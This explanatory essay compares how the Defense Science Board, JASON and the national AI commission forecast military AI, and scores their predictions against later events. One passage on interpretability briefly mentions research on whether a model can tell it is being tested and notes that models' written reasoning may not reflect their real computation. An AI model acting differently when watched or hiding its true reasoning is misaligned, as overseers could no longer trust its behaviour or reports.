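# How fast US advisory panels expected military AI to arrive: the Defense Science Board, JASON and the National Security Commission on AI

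## The three panels and the two meanings of pace

Between 2016 and 2021, three official panels advised the US government on the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), loosely the ability of machines to do tasks that people do with their brains. They were the Defense Science Board, a group of scientists called JASON, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or simply the Commission). Each assessed how far the technology had come and recommended what the Defense Department should do about it. The last of their reports came out more than five years ago, long enough to check whether their expectations for military AI were right.

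### A standing board, a contract and a commission

The Defense Science Board dates from 1956. According to its *History of the DSB*, it grew out of a recommendation of the Hoover Commission, which reviewed how the federal government was organized and wanted a standing committee of outstanding scientists to report to the Pentagon's head of research. Under the *DSB Charter*, the board was a "discretionary" committee, meaning that the Secretary of Defense created it on his own authority and a later Secretary could abolish it the same way. It was also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees of outside advisers to federal agencies to meet and keep their records in public view, with exceptions for secret matters. The board had up to 40 members, most of them technical experts, and usually produced long studies of a single subject, the magazine Aerospace America reported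 in 2026. The Defense Department did not have to take its advice. The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the earliest of the three reports on AI, opens with a notice that its conclusions do not necessarily represent the Department's official position.

JASON does its studies under contract, managed by the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. Its members, mostly academic scientists, choose their own colleagues, which, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group) pointed out, keeps an administration from filling the panel with allies. In *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, Steven Aftergood of FAS (2019) quoted an official's description of the arrangement as it stood until 2019. MITRE had a master contract with the Pentagon that paid for no research by itself, and an agency that wanted a study placed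 an order under it, in effect a small contract of its own. Customers ranged from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Census Bureau. Most of JASON's reports are secret or restricted, but its *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is public.

Congress created the Commission as a temporary body in the fiscal year 2019 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who included technologists, business executives, academic leaders and national security professionals. The Commission was also a federal advisory committee, and it streamed about 15 hours of plenary sessions online and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. It wrote for the President and Congress, who can change laws and budgets,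 while the other two panels wrote for officials inside the Defense Department.

### What each panel had to answer, and when

The panels studied different questions. The Board studied autonomy, by which it meant delegating a decision to software that can choose among courses of action within set limits. JASON studied the science of AI, including the prospects for general AI, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can (JASON calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI). The Commission considered all of national AI policy, from basic research and the workforce to the ethics of military use.

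| Panel | Sponsor | Question | Evidence-gathering | Published | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics | Where can the Department use autonomy in its missions? | Ended August 2015 | June 2016 | Study with recommendations and ten example projects |
| JASON | Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | What explains recent advances in AI, how do they bear on general AI, and what basic research should the Department support? | Briefings in June and July 2016 | January 2017 | Scientific review with findings and recommendations |
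| NSCAI | Congress | What should the government do to advance AI for national security and defense? | From spring 2019 | March 2021 | National strategy, with draft laws and executive orders |

These assignments limited what each panel could know. The Board heard about a sample of the Department's programs, from research to equipment already in service, along with commercial and foreign work. JASON took only unclassified briefings, largely from academics, and heard nothing about systems the Department was developing. Its review is therefore weak evidence of when anyone expected soldiers to have AI, though it is good evidence of what scientists thought AI could do in 2016.

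The Commission was the only one of the three to publish as it worked. It issued an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and several memorandums and special papers in between. It did this because it thought assessing such a changeable technology at one moment was "like trying to catch lightning in a bottle".

The other two panels did try to assess it at one moment, and the moments were awkward ones. The Board stopped gathering information seven months before March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. By the time the study came out the match was three months past, but the evidence in it was ten months old. JASON held its briefings after the match and could take account of it. It listed Go among the tasks at which deep learning already outdid people, and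 remarked that many had thought the game would require something like general intelligence. (Deep learning, the method behind most progress in AI since about 2012, consists of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.)

A few months after JASON's review, in 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Neither the Board nor JASON could have considered it, but the Commission could. It was in the middle of its work in 2020 when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a transformer large enough to write fluent text and pick up many tasks from a few examples. The Commission had disbanded by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public in November 2022, 20 months after the *Final Report*.

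It is fair to hold these dates against a panel only if it wrote that a development was unlikely and the development then came. In that case the panel was wrong, however good its reasons were at the time. It would be unreasonable to call the Board careless because it did not describe chatbots in 2015.

### Capability pace and adoption pace

"How fast is military AI coming?" can mean two things. Capability pace is how fast AI systems gain new abilities, whoever builds them. Adoption pace is how fast armed forces buy, field and learn to use AI that already exists.

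The X-47B shows the difference between capability and adoption. JASON described this unmanned jet, about the size of a strike fighter, while the US Navy was flight-testing it. It could take off from an aircraft carrier, land on one and refuel in the air by itself. The flights showed that a machine could do the job, but they did not show whether the Navy would ever buy such aircraft in large numbers, train crews to work beside them and send them to sea on ordinary deployments. Adoption depends on budgets, testing rules and trust as much as on software.

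The Board had this gap in mind. In the letter accompanying the study, its co-chairs, Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, accepted that the Department was making progress with autonomy but added that world markets were "delivering high-value capabilities at a much more rapid pace". JASON similarly said that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical and that policy now held them back more than technology did. That may have been too generous to the cars of 2017, but JASON was claiming that the capability already existed and had yet to be adopted.

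The pace of AI progress and the pace of military adoption affect each other. The Defense Science Board argued that autonomous capabilities were readily available to both allies and adversaries, so fast commercial progress was a reason for the Department to hurry. But evidence about one pace cannot substitute for evidence about the other. A language model may pass a hard exam without any army using it, and AI may keep advancing while a Pentagon software project runs three years late. A panel could therefore be right about one pace and wrong about the other.

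### Forecasts, deadlines and recommendations

The panels also made different kinds of statement, and not all of them can turn out true or false.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which events can confirm or refute. JASON made one when it approvingly quoted the AI100 Study Panel, a group of prominent AI researchers. The panel had written that machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" did not exist and were not likely to be developed "in the near future".

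A deadline is a date by which something should be done. The Commission's best-known deadline was 2025, by which time it wanted the US military to be "AI-ready", with the digital infrastructure, skills and software to use AI throughout its work. If the military was not ready by then, it was late, but that alone did not mean the Commission had made a bad prediction. A deadline does rest on some assumptions, chiefly that the goal can be reached in time and that missing it will have harmful consequences. Later events provide evidence about those assumptions, but less directly than they do about a forecast.

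The Board told the Department to act immediately to speed up its use of autonomy and to prepare for adversaries who would use it too. Because this is a recommendation, it is neither true nor false, but one can ask whether the Department followed it and gained by doing so.

Advice can also change what happens, so a warning that the military will fall behind may look mistaken later because somebody heeded it. Congress put a number of the Commission's recommendations into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 before the *Final Report* appeared, so the Commission was partly responsible for what the Department did next.

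Many of the genuine forecasts are hard to score because they have no date. The passage that JASON quoted, for example, refers to the "near future". Counted from January 2017, three years would end in January 2020, before GPT-3, and ten years would end in January 2027, well after ChatGPT. The forecast is much easier to meet over three years than over ten, and the wording doesn't settle which was meant. The AI100 panel named 2030 as the end of the period it was considering, but it attached that year to its expectation of useful applications. If the "near future" also runs to 2030, the result isn't in yet. The terms are open to interpretation too. Two people who agree on the date may disagree over whether a program that works through a long task on a person's instructions has goals of its own.

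An undated forecast still has some value because it shows which way its writers leaned and what would have surprised them. The fair way to judge one is to first state how long it is allowed to come true, and to allow every panel the same time.

### What became of the panels

JASON came close to losing its Pentagon backing two years after its review of AI. On March 28, 2019, days before the master contract ran out, the Defense Department canceled the competition for a new one and offered a contract for a single study instead. The responsible office would not tell Aftergood why. According to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019), the Pentagon said it wanted one-off contracts, open to other bidders, and did not mean to cut ties altogether. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, became the temporary sponsor.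 That December, FAS (2019) reported, Congress directed the Department to make a new arrangement with the group. MITRE won a new master contract in 2021, worth up to about $47 million.

JASON is still working, and its report *Plutonium Aging*, on the cores of nuclear weapons, is dated March 25, 2026. The group's management is again in question. In May 2026 the Pentagon asked which research centers might want to manage the group, by then about 70 scholars, once MITRE's contract expired in August, according to a copy of the government notice in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. One MITRE order for managing JASON runs until the end of February 2027, as the contract record in HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026) shows.

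The Commission finished in October 2021, as Congress had intended. That month its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, launched a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) gives it a wider subject, the effect of AI and other emerging technologies on security, the economy and society. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who had led the Commission with Schmidt, joined its board. Miller's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (2021) reports that the team behind the 756-page *Final Report* carried on there with Schmidt's backing.

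The Defense Science Board lost its separate role in 2026. On January 29 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025), approved its merger with the Defense Innovation Board, a smaller panel with members mostly from the private sector. The department's announcement, *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), presented the merger as a move away from "indecisive overlapping groups". A February notice in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee-Science, Technical, and Innovation Board* (2026), added that the department would terminate both older boards once the new one existed.

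The new board has much the same legal status as the old one. The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026) makes it a discretionary committee of at most 40 members, which will lapse in February 2028 unless the Department renews it. It first met in May 2026, according to Aerospace America. Its first assignments concern a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and how the Department delivers software. The Senate Armed Services Committee has since added a provision to its fiscal 2027 defense bill that would establish the board in law, though the bill had stalled when the magazine reported on it in mid-2026.

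## The Defense Science Board's 2016 study: graded technologies and proposed demonstrations

In November 2014 the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked the Defense Science Board to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems that kept the armed forces from using autonomy more widely. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by an earlier task force of the Board, had already blamed the Department's neglect of proven abilities like automatic takeoff and landing on internal obstacles, such as poor design and uncoordinated research. The new study group heard six rounds of briefings between February and July 2015. It made 26 recommendations and estimated the cost of the 15 that proposed specific projects.

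### Autonomy, trust and the 26 recommendations

The Board called a system autonomous only if it could make choices, rather than just follow fixed rules without deviation. A drone that flies a fixed list of waypoints is automated, while one that works out its own way around an enemy radar is autonomous. The Board included programs that never leave a computer, such as planning software, which it called "autonomy at rest", as well as robots and vehicles, which it called "autonomy in motion". This category is broad enough to include both a bank's fraud detector and a torpedo that chooses its target, so evidence that autonomy was spreading in business did not necessarily concern anything the military would use.

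Eleven of the recommendations covered how the Department tests, buys, staffs and manages autonomous systems. Ten proposed demonstrations that could start at once with existing technology. The last five were "stretch problems", contests meant to produce something not yet possible. They were modeled on the driverless-vehicle races run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds much of the Department's more speculative research.

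The Board chose the demonstrations to cover six situations in which it thought autonomy would help most: when decisions must be fast, data are plentiful and varied, radio links are unreliable, many actions need coordinating, the mission is dangerous, or the mission lasts longer than people can endure. Its cost estimates for all ten add up to about $1.2 billion, over periods of two to five years. Because budgets were tight, it proposed no major new weapons program. It also considered the eleven institutional changes far more important than any one project, so its advice can't be judged by the demonstrations alone.

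Most of those changes were meant to build trust. Testers can approve an ordinary weapon once it meets its specification, but software that learns keeps changing after they finish. It may also find a good answer that nobody had specified as correct. The Board therefore wanted testing to continue throughout a system's use, with simulators running thousands of cases and "red teams" playing the enemy to look for weaknesses. The Department's habit of separating tests during development from tests with users hindered this. The Board warned that without trust, the forces would adopt autonomy only for missions they could not carry out otherwise.

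### The "tipping point"

The Board's main judgment was that advances in AI had brought autonomy to a "tipping point" in value, though it admitted that this was difficult to quantify. The study contains no measure of value, no threshold for the tipping point and no comparison with an earlier year.

The study contains many commercial examples. US card companies were screening more than 1,200 transactions a second and could spot a fraud within 10 milliseconds. Mining companies were using vehicles that could dig, haul and dump with little human help. Amazon had bought a maker of warehouse robots in 2012 to relieve a bottleneck. Japanese and US companies had put more than $2 billion into autonomous systems in 2014 alone. The Board was also impressed that IBM's Watson for Oncology could recommend a cancer treatment within 30 seconds, but that speed didn't show that the recommendations were good.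 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022.

The evidence for a tipping point was much weaker in the military than in business. The Department had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of all its aircraft, but people remotely controlled the vast majority of its unmanned systems. The Board described progress toward autonomy as slow.

The Board also did not think that commercial products would transfer easily to war. A company can arrange a warehouse to suit its robots and leave difficult cases to people. An army often has to use machines on terrain it cannot arrange, may have nobody nearby to help them, and must expect enemies to try to fool them, which companies rarely face. These differences are a good reason to expect military adoption to lag behind commercial progress, even in a well-run department.

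The Board still wanted to hurry because adversaries could buy the same products. It pointed to a small carbon-fiber drone on sale for $400 on the Chinese website Alibaba, which had satellite navigation and a thermal sensor and could carry one kilogram. The warning was sound. Since 2022, both sides in Ukraine have used cheap commercial drones in huge numbers to find targets and drop explosives. But people pilot most of those drones, so the war is better evidence for the spread of cheap aircraft than for the value of autonomy.

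The tipping-point claim was right about the direction. AI became much more valuable over the following decade, though largely because of language models, which played no part in the Board's reasoning. But the claim was of little use for planning, because an official who accepted it would have known to move faster, but not how much faster or in which technologies first.

### Technologies now, soon and later

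For that, the official could turn to a table of about 40 technologies that autonomous systems might need. The Board grouped them by function and by when it expected them to be available. These are some of the entries, slightly reworded:

| Function | Available today | Likely in the near term | Possible in the long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Object recognition; sensing across the full spectrum | Human senses such as sight and smell; linking perception to motor skills | High-fidelity touch; scene understanding |
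| Think/Decide | Rule-based decisions; learning from training data | Transparent decision logic; explicit and testable knowledge; recognizing anomalies; learning by doing or watching | Abstraction and transfer of skills; general-purpose reasoning; judgment and intuition |
| Act | Route-finding; strength and endurance | Avoiding obstacles; agility and dexterity | Navigating crowded, changing places; control of machines with many joints |
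| Team | Coordinating several vehicles by rules | Natural language processing; provably correct emergent behavior; trustworthiness under defined conditions | Understanding intent; fully adaptive coordination |

The Board did not define "near term" or "long term" in years, either in the table or in the discussion around it. It repeated an expectation that cars able to drive themselves in limited conditions might be on the road in large numbers by 2017, but it attached no dates to its own grades.

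The project schedules hint at what the Board meant by "near term". It described the ten demonstrations as having near-term benefits and gave none of them more than five years. Ten years from publication, a period that ended in June 2026, is therefore a generous allowance. If a near-term technology still did not exist by then, the Board was too optimistic about it. The long-term grades are harder to fault because the Board wrote only that those technologies "may be" available, which is true whether or not they ever arrive. But if a long-term technology arrived before several near-term ones, the Board had the order wrong.

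The Board assessed the underlying technologies rather than soldiers' use of them, so a good commercial product counts as "available" even if no army has bought it. The grades therefore concern how fast capabilities develop.

#### Language, vision and hands

Natural language processing, software's ability to handle ordinary speech and writing, arrived in time. The Board wanted it partly so that soldiers could talk to drones, and cited Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as an example of a suitable interface. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 four years after the study and ChatGPT a little over six years after it. People can now give an AI system a long task in plain English and have it plan the steps, write the software and report back. The Board's grade was correct, but the Board greatly underestimated what the technology would make possible because it treated language as a way to operate machines, not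 as a route to broader abilities.

Scene understanding, by contrast, came sooner than a reader of the table would have expected. The Board listed object recognition as already available. That means picking out a truck or a person in an image, while scene understanding also requires working out how the things in it are related and what is going on. Since 2023, commercial AI models have been able to answer open questions about photographs, including questions they were not specifically trained on.

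Software has to meet a higher standard in war, and another part of the study helps to define it. In its proposal for drones that would process their own sensor data, the Board described three levels of analysis. The software would first locate objects such as vehicles, then work out which military units they belonged to and how those units were connected, and finally estimate the units' intentions and the threat they posed. Answering a question about a clear photograph shows some of the ability needed for the second level. It is poor evidence of the third, because an enemy may be hiding or staging what the camera sees. The long-term grade therefore looks too cautious for civilian images but may still be reasonable for a battlefield.

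The table lists "agility, dexterity" as a single near-term entry, which was roughly right for agility but somewhat early for dexterity. Four-legged robots that can climb stairs and cross rough ground have been on sale since about 2020. In 2025, nine years after the study, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, and said that it could handle about three quarters of the types of items in its warehouses. That is useful dexterity, but it needed some of the touch sensing that the Board had put in the long-term column, and a warehouse is the sort of orderly place that the Board had warned armies not to count on.

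#### Proof

"Provably correct emergent behavior" is the most ambitious of the near-term entries. Emergent behavior is what a group does when each member follows its own simple rules and nobody directs the whole. The Board illustrated this with fire ants, which cling together in a flood and float as a raft until they reach dry land. With a swarm of drones, a commander would want proof that the rules always produce the intended group behavior and that an enemy cannot provoke the swarm into doing something harmful.

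Engineers can give such proofs for simplified swarms. They can show, for example, that drones following a certain rule will never collide if each one knows its neighbors' positions and can turn quickly enough. The proof doesn't apply when those conditions aren't met, which can happen if jamming hides the neighbors' positions or wind slows the turns. If a large neural network makes the decisions, engineers have no short list of rules to reason from.

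In its chapter on testing, the Board wrote that research was still needed to learn how best to test for emergent behavior, so it is hard to see why a proof was likely in the near term. The entry is defensible if it refers to small groups of machines under fixed conditions, but it was too optimistic as a description of swarms that an army could send against a capable enemy.

#### Transparency

The grade for "transparent decision logic" matters most to the Board's argument, because much of what the Board wrote about trust depended on such transparency. It thought commanders would rely on a machine's advice if the machine could explain and justify that advice in terms they understood. It also thought investigators would need a permanent and comprehensible record after an accident of why the machine had acted as it did.

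Ten years later, researchers still cannot provide this for the most capable AI systems. A large neural network makes its decisions using billions of numbers that its makers did not set by hand, and the field of interpretability tries to work out what those numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) collects the field's unsolved problems. The researchers who wrote it came from more than a dozen organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT.

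At least one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, has since changed his approach. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had adopted a "more pragmatic vision", based on testable tasks relevant to the safety of today's models. His influences included a study of whether an Anthropic model could tell that it was being tested.

Many models now write out their reasoning in words before they answer. This often helps researchers catch problems, but the written reasoning may not faithfully reflect the model's computation, and changes in training can make it less faithful. An investigator in 2026 would have more evidence than one examining a neural network in 2016, but still much less than the permanent record of reasons that the Board had in mind.

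The grade looks more reasonable if "decision logic" meant the logic of planning programs and expert systems, as it easily could have in 2015. Those systems work through explicit rules and can list the ones they used, so that kind of transparency was available in the near term and had been for a long time. But the Board also wrote that deep neural networks might reach a conclusion by a path strikingly different from a person's. It did not foresee that this opaque kind of AI would become by far the most capable.

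#### The order of arrival

These entries suggest that the Board had the order partly backward. It expected machines to become transparent, and their group behavior provable, before they could understand scenes or people's intentions, reason about any subject and transfer skills between tasks. Instead, the broad abilities came first. A single language model can now summarize a report, interpret a photograph and write a program, but nobody can fully explain how it does any of these.

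The likely reason is that the Board pictured progress as adding knowledge piece by piece. Its near-term column includes "explicit and testable knowledge representation", meaning facts and rules written in a form people can inspect. A machine built this way is transparent from the start but becomes general only after someone has written down a great deal. With deep learning, training on enough data gives the machine broad abilities first, and people have to find out afterward how those abilities work.

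The reversal was only partial. Obstacle avoidance and language came in the near term, as expected, and fine touch is still at an early stage. These are only a few of about 40 entries, and a different selection might make the Board look better or worse. But trust depended on the entries for transparency and proof, and trust was supposed to make adoption possible. An officer who planned from the table would have expected the means of checking AI to be ready by the time powerful AI arrived. Instead, the officer would have had to decide whether to use a powerful system with no accepted way to establish when it could be relied on.

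### Clearing mines without people in the minefield

The demonstrations can be checked in a different way, because the Board gave them costs, schedules and a definition of success. One concerned sea mines. In 2015 the Navy could send an underwater drone to search for mines with sonar, but people then had to go through its data to decide which objects were mines. Destroying the mines took a second trip by a remotely operated vehicle, and a crewed ship had to enter the minefield to control it. The Navy's older minehunting ships carried more than 80 people into the danger area.

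The Board wanted to get people out of the minefield and combine the two trips into one. First, the Navy would give an existing drone, such as the MK 18 Mod 2, software to recognize mines on the spot, and the drone would ask a distant operator to confirm what it had found. Next, the Navy would improve Seafox, a small explosive craft steered through a wire, so that it could find the mine again and, under an operator's control, destroy it without a crewed ship nearby. Finally, an unmanned boat or large underwater drone would carry both machines to the minefield. The Board estimated the cost at $60 million a year for three years. It expected the Navy to hand the equipment to the 5th Fleet, whose area includes the Persian Gulf, after four years.

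In 2026 the Navy had to clear mines in earnest in that fleet's waters. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, Iran said it had mined the Strait of Hormuz, and in June the International Maritime Organization put the number of mines in the main shipping lanes at about 80. The Navy had retired its only four minesweepers in the region the year before, although it kept other equipment for the task, according to Ceder (2026), in *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines*. Critics thought the Navy had let the skill decline, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute subtitled *The Mine Gap* (2026) "America Forgot How to Sweep the Sea".

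The best description of the operation is Stephen N R's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz mines*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Unmanned boats and underwater drones with high-resolution sonar searched the seabed, mostly at night. When they found a suspicious object, Navy divers could go out in an inflatable boat, swim to the object and attach an explosive charge. Robotic craft could also destroy mines. No US casualties were reported.

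Machines had therefore taken over much of the search, as the Board had hoped, but people still entered the minefield to destroy what the machines found, even though the proposal's main purpose was to keep them out. Stephen N R also does not specify whether software aboard the drones recognized the mines or people studied the sonar images later. Onboard recognition was central to the plan because two trips could become one only if the drone identified mines as it went.

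It is just as hard to say whether the work went faster. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, announced in late August that the mines were gone. Slayton (2026), in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*, put this four months after the command said it was starting. Kazianis (2026), in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, counted four and a half months and noted that the command was referring to the transit routes, not the whole strait. Nobody can judge progress from these durations without knowing how many mines there were or how long an older force would have needed. The figure of 80 may be wrong, since the only confirmed sighting of a mine that the Financial Times cited was by a Pakistani survey ship in May.

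Little connects the operation with the Board's advice. Stephen N R does not mention the 2016 study, and the Board acknowledged that the Navy's research office was already working on a way to find and destroy mines in one trip. The Navy's main replacement for its minesweepers, a set of drones, helicopters and sonar for its Littoral Combat Ships, also predated the study and did not reach initial operational capability until 2023. Even if the operation had used no divers, it would have been hard to tell how much credit the Board deserved.

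Adoption has continued. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*, the Navy is buying more Lionfish, a small mine-hunting drone. Stephen N R's *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure* reports that Iran claimed in late September to have captured a REMUS 600. The MK 18 Mod 2, which the Board wanted to improve, is a version of that vehicle. If the claim is true, it illustrates another of the Board's concerns, that an enemy may capture an autonomous machine working far from its operators, along with its data.

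### A team of drones for small units

Another demonstration was meant to help small groups of soldiers on the ground, who rarely had drones overhead when they needed them. The Board said that the Raven, a light drone that a unit could carry, took two soldiers to launch, and a unit under surprise attack could not spare them. Larger drones such as the Reaper cost too much to assign to every squad and might arrive after the fight was over.

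The Board proposed keeping 10 to 40 medium-sized drones in the air over a wide area, ready for any unit that called. Some would carry equipment for surveillance, some for jamming or relaying radio signals, and some for attack. A soldier would state an objective through a phone app or an earpiece, and the drones would decide among themselves which of them should go and what each should do. They would keep operating if the enemy jammed their radios, but they could not use lethal force without a working link.

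The prototype was to have at least ten aircraft and cost $40 million over three years. The Marine Corps would test it in a training exercise with DARPA and the Navy's research office. The Board specified flights of at least 12 hours and a load of 2 to 12 kilograms. It also wanted a crew of no more than three to be able to land, refuel and relaunch an aircraft in under 15 minutes. The drones would carry a harmless substitute instead of real weapons.

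This was a lot to ask in three years, judging by the Board's own table, which places "fully adaptive coordination" in the long term. A ten-aircraft prototype could have worked with less, and the Board may have thought that its proposal fell short of "fully" adaptive. Still, a team that organizes itself to meet the changing needs of many units comes close to that description.

DARPA later showed that important parts of the idea could work. In its CODE program, which had begun before the study came out, drones over Arizona in 2018 divided up tasks and continued their mission after losing contact with their human commander. Its OFFSET program, announced six months after the study, aimed to give infantry in cities swarms of up to 250 small flying and driving robots. At the last OFFSET field experiment, in November 2021, one person from the contractor Raytheon BBN controlled 130 robots, far more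 than the Board had asked for. But most were small battery-powered craft that could run only briefly, so the experiment did not test how to keep a swarm overhead for half a day.

Common aims do not prove that the Board's study led to either program, and CODE predates the study. They do show that the capability was closer than its long-term grade implied.

Small units did begin to get more drones, but most were simple ones with a human pilot each. In 2025 the Marine Corps set up an Attack Drone Team to learn to fight with small exploding drones of the kind used in Ukraine, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Even Replicator, the Department's 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, aimed more at fielding large numbers than at having one team serve many squads. The Board had regarded the need for soldiers to launch and fly the aircraft as the main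 obstacle. The Marines accepted that need, presumably because the simple drones were cheap, available and already proven in a war. This route to drone support was faster than the Board had expected and needed hardly any autonomy.

### An air attack plan in one hour

The third proposal was a stretch problem, meaning the Board did not claim that existing technology could solve it. In a large air campaign, planners write a new master air attack plan every day. The plan matches aircraft and weapons to targets and sets out the support they need, such as refueling and protection against enemy air defenses. It forms the core of the air tasking order, which assigns missions to each unit. Up to 50 people spent 12 hours on each plan, working mostly by hand. They had to finish a full day before the first takeoff to leave time for writing and distributing the order.

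That process was too slow for moving targets, and commanders had already begun to work around it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they sent aircraft to assigned areas without fixed targets and told the pilots later what to hit. According to an analysis the Board cited, almost 80 percent of the targets struck were outside the formal order. This worked well enough against Iraq, but the Board feared that a stronger enemy would start one operation to occupy American planners, then switch to another when it was too late for them to change course.

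It therefore asked the Air Force's research laboratory for software that would produce a new plan and tasking order within one hour of the choice of targets. This was a bigger change than cutting 12 hours to one, because the hour also had to cover the order. The laboratory would spend the first year designing an open system that many companies could contribute to. At least two teams would then compete to meet a series of time limits, such as 12 hours, then six and then one. The 12-hour limit only required the software to work as fast as people. The last test would take place at Red Flag, a large and realistic air combat exercise.

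The Board put the cost at $25 million a year and proposed a test every 18 to 24 months until someone succeeded, with no end date. If the teams met each of the three limits at the first attempt, the program would take five and a half to seven years and cost about $140 million to $175 million. A program started in 2017 would then have produced the one-hour plan by 2024 at the latest.

The Air Force did speed up part of the work, using a more modest method. In 2016, members of the Defense Innovation Board visited the air operations center in Qatar and found planners arranging refueling flights on a whiteboard. The visit led to Jigsaw, a program that a small team of programmers and Air Force staff put into use the next year. It cut the time needed to plan those flights from most of a working day to a few hours. The team grew into a software unit called Kessel Run, and from 2021 planners for the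 Middle East used its programs to prepare the attack plan and the tasking order.

These were real improvements, but they came mainly from replacing whiteboards and outdated programs, and people still made most of the choices. Neither attempted the one-hour plan. They do support the Board's remark that better planning tools would not be enough without changes in staffing and in how people worked. Jigsaw succeeded because programmers sat with the planners and changed the software as they learned what was needed.

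More recent experiments suggest that the speed is achievable. In 2025 the Air Force gave battle managers and AI software the same tactical problems. The software proposed courses of action within seconds, while the people took many minutes. An Air Force general describing the results said that some of the software's suggestions would not have worked. The problems were also much smaller than a day's plan for a whole campaign. If planners have to check a machine's plan line by line, they may lose much of the time it saved, and they can skip the checking only if they have good reason to trust the machine. The lack of transparency is therefore likely to limit how fast the Air Force can plan, even when the software is fast enough.

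### Useful without general AI

The Board thought that the Department could get great value from autonomy without waiting for general AI, by building systems with a limited scope for particular purposes. One of its examples was Memex, a DARPA program to improve internet searches on specialized subjects.

The record supports this view. A sonar drone can search the seabed without being able to hold a conversation, and fraud detectors were already worth using when the Board wrote its study. The view was also sound advice at the time, because a department that put off autonomy until someone solved general intelligence would have missed years of useful work without knowing how long it would have to wait.

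The study is a weaker guide to what the Department should have built next. Limited systems are useful, but they are not necessarily the quickest or cheapest way to every application, and the Board had little reason in 2015 to consider general-purpose ones. A specialized program needs its own data, developers and tests, while a general-purpose language model can take on a new office task after someone describes it in a paragraph. For work that is mainly reading, writing and programming, general systems have turned out to be the easier starting point, though explaining their output is still a problem.

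The Board also hoped for systems of broader scope. It expected significant benefits from machines that could infer a commander's intent and act sensibly in situations that neither designer nor operator had foreseen. Such machines would need a good deal of general understanding, so the Board's table lists "understanding intent" as a long-term possibility. The mine-clearing project could succeed without it. The drone team would have needed some of it to serve a squad that had no time to explain, and the air-planning software would have needed more, because it had to anticipate an enemy who was trying to mislead it.

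## JASON's 2017 review: deep learning, general AI and engineering reliability

The Board had advised the Defense Department not to wait for general AI, and seven months later JASON gave similar advice after reviewing the science. The review covered only basic research, which the Pentagon's budget calls "6.1" work. JASON's members heard three days of talks, on June 27 and 28 and July 6, 2016, from speakers arranged by the sponsor's office, and also spent several full days in discussion. They had no access to the Department's own projects, so they relied on the science and on commercial experience to work out what AI would mean for soldiers.

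### Four questions about general AI

The sponsor already had a theory. Its instructions to JASON said that intelligent robots worked reasonably well in narrow, orderly settings but coped badly with the open and uncertain ones in which armed forces operate. To fix this, the sponsor believed, the Department had to develop the science of general AI. It then asked four questions, here in simpler words:

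| Question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way? | Generally no. Progress is enormous and widely useful, but it still comes one domain at a time. |
| Can machines reason, plan and solve problems in large, uncertain, partly known settings? | Deep learning works in some of them, most notably for self-driving vehicles in cities, but this does not come from elements of general intelligence. |
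| Do scientists understand human social thinking well enough to build systems that users trust, and that can represent users' goals, plans and perspectives? | On trust, no. On representing users' goals, there is considerable potential. |
| Can people trust AI agents to perform correctly, and verify that they will? | Methods for checking them are immature. The Department could help to turn AI into a true engineering discipline. |

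The answer about self-driving vehicles undermined the sponsor's theory. If deep learning could steer a car through a city without general intelligence, other machines might also learn to cope with messy surroundings from enough examples. JASON also thought that general AI was unnecessary for the "Third Offset Strategy", the Pentagon's plan at the time for keeping a technological lead over its strongest rivals. The plan included systems that react faster than people and weapons that keep working under electronic attack. JASON expected ordinary AI research to supply all of the technology the plan needed.

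### The case for a "modest" investment

JASON recommended that the Department's spending on general AI be "modest". It began its argument by attributing the recent progress to faster chips and larger sets of labeled data, which pair each input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. Researchers had worked out the main ideas of deep learning by the 1980s, but for more than 20 years they lacked fast enough chips and enough labeled data.

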